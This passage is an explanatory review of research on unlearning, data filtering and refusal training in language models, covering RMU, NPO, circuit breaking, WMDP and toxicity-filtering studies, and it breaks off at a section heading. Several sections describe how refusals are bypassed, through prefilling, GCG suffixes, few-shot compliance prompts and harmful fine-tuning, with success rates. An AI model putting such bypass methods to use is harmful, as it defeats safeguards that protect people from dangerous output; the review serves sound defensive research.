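# Unlearning dangerous knowledge and its effects on refusal training and other safeguards

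## What are refusal training and unlearning, and why might they conflict?

Large language models learn from text, some of which explains how to do dangerous things. Developers have two broad ways to keep a model from passing this information on. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that the model loses chosen knowledge or can no longer use it. A developer might reasonably want both, but it is unclear whether a model can still refuse well after unlearning.

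*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives "How can I synthesize anthrax?" as an example of a hazardous prompt. A model with refusal training declines to answer, but it retains its knowledge of the microbiology, so an attacker who gets past the refusal gets the answer. Getting past it can be easy. In a prefilling attack, for instance, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested this attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with refusal training. The model complied with 12.4% of harmful requests without an attack and 84.9% under prefilling.

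The other model has lost the microbiology and has had no refusal training. If the knowledge is gone, clever prompting cannot bring it out, but the model will still try to answer. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, from the training text of models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, then asked the models ordinary health questions. One reply classed bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Another was fluent but wrongly linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. Wrong instructions for producing anthrax are less dangerous than correct ones, but the same model will also make up answers for a veterinary student who asks about anthrax in cattle.

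Such a model also has no defence against a user who supplies the missing facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without text on biological threats, then tested them on 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A working refusal would have stopped that request, and missing knowledge would have made the prefilling attack less effective, which is the usual argument for using the two defences together.

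### How a model learns to refuse

The first stage of training, pretraining, adjusts a language model's weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Pretraining is indiscriminate, so the model learns virology along with recipes and case law. Fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on chosen examples, then turns the model into an assistant. Safety fine-tuning is any training after pretraining that aims at safe behaviour, and refusal training is one part of it.

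In a small-scale example of refusal training, Rathi and Radford took models that could already chat and trained them further on medical questions paired with one-sentence refusals and general questions paired with ordinary answers. Without the general questions, a model could meet its training target by refusing everything. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds to see whether they had learned to refuse the medical ones and answer the rest. Developers of deployed models also train on preferences. People mark which of two responses is safer or better, and training makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind.

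Either way, the training changes what the model tends to do but leaves what it knows how to do largely intact. According to Zou and colleagues, an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach the model's harmful internal states.

Refusal rates for unlearned models depend partly on how refusals are counted. Rathi and Radford had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge each reply. Other researchers search replies for keywords, and the list in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) includes "However" and "illegal" as well as the expected "I cannot". A full and harmful answer can easily contain "However" and so be counted as a refusal. If a model has lost its knowledge and produces babble, its reply may contain none of the keywords and so not count as a refusal, even though it reveals nothing.

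### How developers take knowledge out

The most direct approach is data filtering, which leaves the chosen material out of pretraining so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered whole documents. They flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list, and a small classifier can then select which flagged documents to drop. With the keyword list alone, they discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, since a mostly harmless page can contain a few dangerous phrases. In one variant, the flagged tokens stay in the context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

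Filtering commits the developer before an expensive pretraining run. Unlearning works on a finished model, and its simplest form, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. The developer collects a forget set, the examples whose content should go, and trains the model to predict them worse. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write this as a loss to minimise:

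$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, $D_F$ is the forget set, x is a prompt, and y is the text that follows it in the forget set. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to y given x, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the forget set. A smaller loss means the model assigns a lower probability to y.

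Because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, gradient ascent keeps pushing about as hard on an example the model has already forgotten as on one it still knows, and the weights drift further from where they began. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent by itself, general performance soon dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish. Developers therefore usually add a retain set, which contains examples on which behaviour should stay the same, and a second term in the loss that rewards the model for predicting those examples well.

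Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' repair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, β is a positive constant that the experimenter picks, and r is the current model's probability for an example divided by the reference's. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start, when r = 1, and shrinks towards zero as r does. With β = 1, this factor is about a fiftieth for an example whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value. On TOFU, a test in which a model must forget some of 200 invented authors, earlier methods did poorly at forgetting a tenth of the data,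 while NPO gave reasonable results at half.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, comes from Li and colleagues and works inside the model. As text passes through a model, each layer turns every token into a long vector of numbers, its activation. RMU has one loss term for the forget set and one for the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\left\lVert M_{\text{upd}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

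$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\left\lVert M_{\text{upd}}(t)-M_{\text{froz}}(t)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The passages $x_f$ and $x_r$ come from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$ and the retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$, and $L_f$ and $L_r$ are their lengths in tokens. For each token t, $M_{\text{upd}}(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and $M_{\text{froz}}(t)$ is the activation at the same layer of an untouched copy. The vector **u** has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and the constant c scales it. The double bars with the raised 2 mean squared distance, and α weights the retain term. Minimising the sum pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless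 vector that later layers cannot process, and keeps the activations on other text as they were. Li and colleagues updated only three layers.

For biology, the forget set was a collection of research papers and the retain set was WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. WikiText worked better than biology texts because training on it did not restore the removed knowledge. Neither set consists of conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, so no part of the loss directly protects refusal.

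Zou and colleagues developed circuit breaking from RMU to prevent harmful output in general. Their forget term is the cosine similarity between the new and original activations on harmful text, with negative values counted as zero, so it has no further effect once the new activations are at right angles to the original ones. A retain term again penalises changes to activations on benign text. For models that already refuse, they added refusals to the retain set and found that this helped the models keep refusing correctly. They also removed the requests from the harmful examples, leaving only the replies, so that training would target the state a model is in after its refusal has failed. On the Llama model, compliance under prefilling fell from 84.9% to 3.3%.

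It is doubtful how much information any of these methods deletes. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) considers current techniques much closer to refusal training than to removing information.

### Measuring what is gone

Most of this work relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li and colleagues released along with RMU. It has 4,157 questions in the preprint of *The WMDP Benchmark* and 3,668 in the conference version. To avoid publishing real weapons knowledge, the experts who wrote the questions asked about its precursors, neighbouring topics and components. Guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues tracked general knowledge with MMLU, a broad academic exam in the same format, and found that RMU greatly lowered WMDP scores while lowering MMLU scores only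 slightly.

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after RMU | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The MMLU averages hide some damage to knowledge closely related to the unlearning target. On Zephyr-7B, RMU also unintentionally removed knowledge of introductory virology and basic computer security.

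A model can score well above chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and they built a stricter subset by removing questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. In the test's favour, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Papers were still using the biology and cybersecurity parts in September 2026, including *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure*.

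The standard WMDP procedure takes as the model's answer whichever of the letters A to D is assigned the highest probability, so the model has no way to decline. The score therefore measures knowledge but not refusal, and a study of how unlearning affects refusal needs a separate refusal test.

### The case for a conflict

Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves protective purposes as well as harmful ones. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that removing it "can create blind spots in the model's safety mechanisms". For example, a model that no longer understands software vulnerabilities in detail might fail to spot and avoid similar ones in a new setting. Developers may therefore have to keep some of the knowledge they set out to remove in order to keep the model's safeguards working.

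They claim more broadly that safeguards can affect one another. A mechanism designed for one domain may create a weakness in another, and repeated rounds of unlearning and retraining may make a model harder to modify later. Combining several safety techniques can compound the loss in general performance. They also suggest that a model stripped of knowledge about chemical or biological weapons could arrive at new synthesis routes that are harder to detect.

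The paper is a survey and reports no experiments testing these arguments. It also switches between "may" and "can" without marking which claims rest on observation. Its security example differs from refusal because it concerns a model that must avoid a flaw in its own work, which plainly takes expertise. How much knowledge refusal needs probably depends on how openly people ask. Declining the anthrax request might take very little, because even a person who knew no microbiology would be wary of the word "anthrax" next to "synthesize". The argument is stronger for disguised requests. Someone who asks about one step of a procedure and never names the organism may sound like any graduate student, and only a reader who knows where the step leads will see the problem.

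Rathi and Radford describe the same concern about data filtering, that a model may need to know about a dangerous subject to respond to it properly, for example by refusing. In discussions of filtering, this concern goes back at least to 2021.

### Three questions under one worry

Discussions of the conflict tend to run together three questions that call for different experiments.

Data filtering offers the cleanest test of whether a model needs dangerous knowledge to learn to refuse requests for it. A filtered model never had the knowledge, and nobody has edited its weights afterwards, so if refusal training works poorly on the filtered subject, the likely reason is that the model lacks the knowledge. Barez and colleagues describe blind spots of this kind.

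Unlearning could damage refusal even if refusing requires no expertise, because gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all change weights that the model also uses for other things, possibly including refusal. A clear sign of this would be a model that has unlearned virology and begins to help with fraud, which it knows as much about as before. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), unlearning that deliberately cancelled a direction in the activations associated with refusal also stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, which shows that unlearning and refusal can involve the same internal mechanisms. That result doesn't establish whether standard unlearning does anything similar by accident, and the answer may differ between a method like RMU with Wikipedia as its retain set and circuit breaking with refusals in its retain set.

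Refusal training and unlearning may fail against the same attacks, even if neither weakens the other. Suppose each alone stops nine attacks in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets through both. If the same attacks defeat both, one in ten gets through, and the second defence adds nothing. An attacker who can fine-tune the model, for example, might undo the refusals and restore the knowledge in a single run. Tests of each safeguard alone can't measure how often both fail, so testers also need to attack a model that has both.

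Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. For example, if a model trained on filtered data learned to refuse well, that would show that refusal doesn't require the knowledge, but not whether RMU breaks refusal in a model that already has the knowledge.

### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "unlearning" itself. In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that it now names too many different tasks. They would keep it for its older meaning, which comes from privacy law and requests to delete personal data. Under that definition, a model trained on a dataset D has unlearned a precisely specified forget set F within D if it is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on D without F. None of the methods above meets this standard. Yoon and colleagues classify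 gradient ascent and NPO as methods that suppress outputs, and RMU and circuit breaking as methods that obfuscate internal representations. In their view, WMDP measures how well a capability has been suppressed.

They also point out that some papers count refusal as unlearning and train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. A model that refuses everything appears to have forgotten perfectly on tests that only check whether it reproduces the right answer. Asking whether unlearning harms refusal makes little sense when the unlearning is refusal training on a new subject.

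Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, agree that "unlearning" covers too much, but they define it the opposite way. They call undoing the effect of particular examples "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept those examples represent, so that the model resembles one trained without any example of it. If a developer removes the influence of a thousand virology papers but ten thousand others remain in the training data, the developer has only untrained those papers, because the model still knows virology. By this definition, RMU's aim does count as unlearning, whether or not RMU achieves it.

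Both camps measure success against a model that never saw the material, which is what data filtering is meant to produce directly. Safety researchers mostly still use "unlearning" loosely, to mean any change to a trained model's weights that removes chosen knowledge or makes it unusable. Researchers who use the term this way need to name the method each time, because a result about refusal after gradient ascent may not hold after circuit breaking.

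## Are models that saw less toxic text harder to keep safe?

The oldest evidence on whether a model must learn about harm to avoid it comes from research on toxic text, meaning insults, threats, profanity and attacks on groups of people. Developers often filter this text out of pretraining data, on the sensible assumption that models imitate what they are trained on. Some researchers think filtering can backfire because a model trained on few examples of toxic text will be worse at recognising it, and therefore harder to train or steer away from it.

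In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team behind WMDP) compare a model that saw less toxic text to a speaker who gives offence without knowing it. They build on earlier findings that safety fine-tuning bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic output rather than removing them. They reason that if developers can't remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, it may be better to strengthen that knowledge so that the model can better distinguish what to avoid.

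The drawback of training a model on more toxic text is that it will produce more of it until a safeguard stops it. Models should therefore be compared by how toxic they are after safety training, which the earliest study did not measure.

### Filtering and recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the first step in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a larger study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They filtered two public collections of text, C4 (web pages) and the Pile (web pages, books, code, papers and more). Their main filter was Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, which scores a document from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. They removed documents that scored above a threshold, and tried five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried removing any document that contained a word from a list of rude words,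 and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

To measure how much toxic text each model generated, 25 continuations of each prompt were sampled and scored with Perspective API. To measure how well each model identified toxic text, it was fine-tuned on labelled examples from several hate-speech datasets and tested on new ones. The last two columns below give identification scores on two of the datasets, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

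| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxic output from harmless prompts | Toxigen | DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (least toxic removed) | 92.2% | 49.6% | 91.4 | 85.7 |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 91.1 | 84.2 |
| Scores above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | 34.8% | 90.5 | 82.8 |
| Rude-word list | 78.6% | 31.8% | 90.7 | 81.8 |
| Scores above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | 19.8% | 90.2 | 75.6 |

The strictest filter roughly halved toxic output, though Perspective API did both the filtering and the scoring, so part of the drop may be specific to that classifier. The filtered models were also worse at identifying toxic text, by an amount that varied widely between tests. Scores on Toxigen barely changed, but on the fourth round of DynaHate, a deliberately difficult set of hateful messages, they fell by almost nine points, even though the models had been fine-tuned on labelled examples. Across all the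 identification tests, the average fall was 5.2% for models trained on C4 and 2.7% for those trained on the Pile.

The kind of text removed seems to matter more than the amount. The strictest filter removed 39% of the text, so the models may simply have had less to learn from. But the inverse filter also removed text and gave the best identification score on every dataset, and a separate filter for writing quality discarded more than half of C4 and still improved identification by 1.8%.

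Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers prioritize a model's ability to identify toxic text during pretraining, since other methods can reduce toxic output later. They didn't try any of those methods on their own models, so their claim that the methods would work was still a guess.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li and colleagues tested both steps. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point increments. The largest run used 25.7 billion tokens, which is very small by current standards.

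Li and colleagues then tried to make the models less toxic in two ways. They used a prompt asking for respectful output, and they used steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the activations. They looked for that direction in the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They then picked the 30 heads that best distinguished toxic text and pushed their activations away from toxicity at three strengths.

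The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. The prompts came from Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means the intervention has damaged the model's general ability.

| Intervention | Toxigen, clean / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean / 10% 4chan | Loss, clean / 10% 4chan |
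|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. Under every intervention, it was less toxic. But steering did more damage to the 4chan model, so comparing the two at the same strength overstates its advantage. Medium steering on the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering on the clean one (a loss of 2.85 against 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The evidence favors the 4chan model more clearly under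 weak steering. It then had less damage than the clean model under medium steering, and its output was far less toxic on Toxigen and about equally toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose at higher percentages, but stayed below the clean model's level. Li and colleagues chose 10% after seeing these results and advise developers to find their own percentage by experiment.

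The fine-tuning results are more relevant here than the steering results, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights, as refusal training does, and steering does not. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, toxicity on Toxigen was nearly the same for the model trained without 4chan data (39.27) and the model trained with 10% 4chan data (37.62). The difference was large after direct preference optimisation (DPO), the form of preference training from which NPO was adapted. The model without 4chan data scored 38.86 on Toxigen and 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the 10% model scored 27.45 and 13.02. Both kinds of fine-tuning used general assistant data, so neither was refusal training in the strict sense.

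The experiment closest to a test of refusal used an attack called GCG, which searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model, so the 4chan text gave no protection by itself. With strong steering, the rates were 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests out of 200 that could easily be chance.

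### Why more examples might help

Li and colleagues explain their results by the way models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap, and pushing on one moves others. They define the entanglement of a concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\left|v_i\cdot v_j\right|$$

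Each v is a vector of length 1 that gives a concept's direction. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept can change without affecting any other, and 1 means that it shares its direction with another concept completely. If a model stores N concepts in M dimensions and N is larger than M, the highest entanglement among them can't be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

Concepts that are rare in the training data seem to be the most entangled with other concepts. Li and colleagues trained toy models with four dimensions on sequences from three artificial sources, with 12 features in all, and gave one source less data than the others. That source's features were the most entangled when its data was scarce. As its data increased, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8. By analogy, a model trained on clean text may store toxicity along a direction that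 it also uses for unrelated concepts, so that steering against toxicity damages those too.

The toy model probably exaggerates the crowding. For 12 features in four dimensions, the formula gives a minimum of 0.43. For 1,024 dimensions, the width Li and colleagues report for their Olmo-1B models, that minimum is at most about 0.03, however many concepts there are. Concepts in a real model may still overlap far more than this, but lack of room wouldn't be the reason.

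Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in Olmo-1B itself. On each attention head, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell toxic from harmless text. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained on 25% 4chan data than for the clean one. More heads also reached high accuracy, and steering uses those heads. This supports their explanation, but the average difference in accuracy is small compared with the differences in steered toxicity.

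### Filtering compared with rewriting

Toxicity in this narrow sense is mostly about tone. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of harmful content, including fraud, malware and physical harm, and gave their models actual refusal training. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web pages that classifiers had scored for risk from 0 (safe) to 5.

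Their recipe left pages scoring 0 unchanged. Another language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent tells a child what happened. Pages scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. The same material was also used to write educational articles on why such behaviour is wrong.

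After pretraining, Maini and colleagues gave every model the same instruction tuning, about a tenth of which was refusal training. They next fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Even harmless fine-tuning like this can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Compliance after maths fine-tuning |
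|---|---|
| All pages, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education as well | 20.0% |

Filtering alone did somewhat worse than no filtering, and the full recipe did much better than either. Maini and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had not learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because its training data contained none. That is a plausible explanation for the five-point gap. The larger gains further down the table are weaker evidence for it, because the later additions contain refusals and moral instruction as well as information about harm. A model might benefit from practice at refusing without learning much about what it refuses. The rewritten pages come closest to adding knowledge alone, but they also include explanations of why the content is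 harmful.

Maini and colleagues also tested a measure that relies more directly on recognizing harmful text. They inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe text, so that the model learned to expect the marker around harmful content. During generation, they repeatedly discarded the half of the candidate continuations after which the model assigned the marker the highest probability. Compliance fell to about 8% when they added this to the full recipe, but was about 30% when they introduced the marker only during fine-tuning. The method works only if the model can tell harmful text from harmless text, and the model apparently learned that distinction much more durably in pretraining.

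O'Brien and colleagues, whose own filtering had worked well against biological knowledge, retested two of these models, the baseline and a filtered one. Maini and colleagues had used harmless fine-tuning, but O'Brien and colleagues used deliberate attacks. In one, they fine-tuned the models on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the baseline. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable than the baseline to a few-shot attack, where the prompt contains examples of compliant answers to harmful requests and the model tends to imitate them. Two other attacks had little effect on either model.

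The filtered model thus did slightly better than the baseline after harmful fine-tuning and slightly worse after harmless fine-tuning, which is weak evidence either way. The few-shot result is clearer evidence that filtering has a downside. Later safeguards may be able to correct it, since O'Brien and colleagues found circuit breaking effective on these models. They also caution that results from models this small may not hold for large ones.

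### Later studies

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shares several authors with *Safety Pretraining* and reuses its data, so it is more a follow-up than an independent replication. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and other measures at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before any fine-tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling, which agrees with the earlier result.

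The safest models, however, were those that began with only safe text and saw harmful text after 20% or 60% of pretraining. The model that saw harmful text from the start was less safe, which suggests that exposure isn't all that matters. Earlier introduction also made it easier for probes to separate safe from harmful text, so the model with the clearest internal distinction was not the one that behaved most safely. This casts some doubt on the second step of the argument, which assumes that better recognition leads to better control. But Sam and colleagues found that early introduction worked best when they used the warning marker to guide generation, so a clear distinction may help mainly when the generation method uses it.

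In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) changed only the end of pretraining. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. After identical fine-tuning that included refusals, all six refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate.

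The difference appeared in the next stage, when Lu and colleagues applied DPO with general preference data. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The gap was widest on the unsafe prompts from XSTest, where the rates fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points. They counted refusals by keyword, a method with known weaknesses, but a trained classifier gave the same label to at least 97% of replies and showed a gap of similar size. The pattern also held with a form of reinforcement learning and in a second family of models.

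The other four copies did little or no better than the web copy. One of them was trained on prose about how AI systems ought to behave, so discussion of good conduct was not enough. This is some of the better evidence that a model benefits from seeing bad behaviour, but the safety text pairs its bad examples with critiques, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Another copy was trained on web text from a different quality filter. That filter isn't designed to remove toxicity, so the result has little bearing on whether toxicity filtering does harm.

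Maini and colleagues saw refusal fail at the same stage. Right after refusal training, both their standard model and the one with the full recipe refused nearly all harmful requests. Their refusal rates diverged only after training on the maths problems. Pretraining data may therefore affect how long refusals last more than whether a model can learn to refuse. A developer who tests a model only once, straight after refusal training, would miss this effect.

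The timing and amount of safety text also matter. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the safety text had to come last, and its benefit nearly vanished when it amounted to only a few ten-thousandths of the preceding training, as 500 million tokens would be for a model trained on trillions. This order may not always matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied how text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems affects a model's own behavior. After post-training, models that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that saw it only in the final 1%.

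There is also evidence that a model can become much less toxic without learning more from toxic text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that traces toxic behaviour to particular tokens in the training data and suppresses their influence during training. It reduced toxicity by up to ten times compared with untreated models and up to three times compared with methods such as DPO. This weakens the practical case for adding toxic text such as 4chan posts to the training data, but it doesn't show how well refusals would last in such a model.

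### From toxic language to technical knowledge

Most of the models in these experiments had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and some had very little training. Large models are trained on far more text, and no filter is perfect, so even a filtered collection could contain more toxic examples than all of Li and colleagues' 4chan data. It is unclear whether a small share of a very large collection would be enough for a model to learn the concept of toxicity. Under Li and colleagues' explanation, the share matters because rare concepts compete with common ones for room in the model, but a wider model has more room.

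A bigger difficulty in applying these results to the removal of dangerous knowledge is that toxicity is largely a manner of speaking and uses ordinary words. After a filter removes abusive pages, the same words remain in novels, news reports and court records, so the model still has to judge from context whether a sentence is an insult. A model that has never seen medical text has an easier task in learning to refuse medical questions because, as Rathi and Radford point out, it mainly has to tell tokens it has seen in training from tokens it hasn't.

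Failed refusals also have different consequences for toxicity and for dangerous knowledge. A model needs almost no information to be abusive, so filtering out toxic text may lead to the abuse it was meant to prevent if it makes refusals less durable. A model without knowledge of virology has none to pass on even if it stops refusing, unless the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that the need to understand harm applies to propensities such as toxicity and not to precise technical knowledge. The toxicity studies can't settle that, but they do give developers a reason to keep some examples of harmful requests, along with good responses, in the training data. These examples don't need to contain the technical details that would make a harmful answer useful.

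## Can a model learn to refuse questions on a subject it was never taught?

To test refusal on a technical subject, Rathi and Radford trained their medically filtered models to refuse medical questions. The most thoroughly filtered model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training. This suggests that a model doesn't have to understand a subject to learn to refuse questions about it.

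They chose medicine because even their largest models were too small to show measurable skill at anything dangerous. They defined medicine to include symptoms, treatments, virology, immunology and neurology, but not psychiatry or public health. They wanted the models to keep biology, much as a developer removing weapons research would want to keep ordinary microbiology.

### Three ways to take out medicine

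Rathi and Radford filter tokens in two ways, which they call loss masking and removal. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", and a classifier flags "insert the catheter" as medical. Under loss masking, the model still sees the flagged words and learns to predict "before lunch" from a context that includes them, but it isn't trained to predict the flagged words themselves. Removal replaces the flagged words with placeholders, so the model doesn't see them. Document filtering keeps or drops the whole page.

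Document filtering removes some unrelated text and misses some of the text it targets. The document classifier flagged 18% of pages as medical, but only half the tokens on those pages were medical by Rathi and Radford's own labels. Only about 23% of all pages had no medical tokens, so the unflagged pages still contained many medical phrases.

Removal was much more effective. On medical text, the largest model trained with removal did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about a thirtieth for document filtering. All the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their scores on unrelated subjects held up, though the token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology. Their written answers differed more. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model answered that they eat contaminated food.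 The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong bacteria. The loss-masking model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the removal model described a kind of cell division.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, which they applied to unfiltered models with medical papers as the forget set and books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set. They then fine-tuned every model on medical papers, as an attacker with access to the weights might, until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed the fewest fine-tuning tokens. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many, the loss-masking model three times as many, and the removal model 13 times as many.

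Before this fine-tuning, the RMU model had seemed to have the least medical knowledge of all the models. Its loss on medical text was about three times that of the removal model, but it fell steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps. The gap between RMU and filtering also widened with model size. An RMU model probably still has much of the knowledge in its weights, so a filtered model is better for testing whether refusal requires knowledge.

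### The refusal experiment

Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions that people commonly type into search engines. They also trained the models to answer questions from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, after removing its medical questions. They chose Alpaca because its sentences are built much like those in HealthSearchQA, which makes it harder for a model to tell the two apart by style alone. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

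The removal model refused medical questions at about twice the unfiltered model's rate, while the loss-masking model refused slightly fewer of them than the unfiltered model. Neither showed a notable rise in refusals on Alpaca. The document-filtered model refused general questions almost as often as medical ones, so it did not learn to distinguish them well.

A refusal rate can only double if it starts at 50% or less, so the unfiltered model must have failed to refuse around half of the medical questions or more. It knew the most about medicine and had the same refusal training, yet it learned the task poorly. Missing knowledge therefore need not get in the way of refusal training, though a filtered model might not beat an unfiltered one after the much longer safety fine-tuning that deployed models receive.

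In a second version of the experiment, Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse by producing one special token instead of a sentence. The removal model again refused far more medical questions than the unfiltered model, the loss-masking model matched the unfiltered one, and the document-filtered model refused slightly fewer. The document-filtered model refused few general questions this time, so its earlier trouble with them may have come more from learning to write refusals than from telling medicine apart from other subjects.

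### Familiar and unfamiliar words

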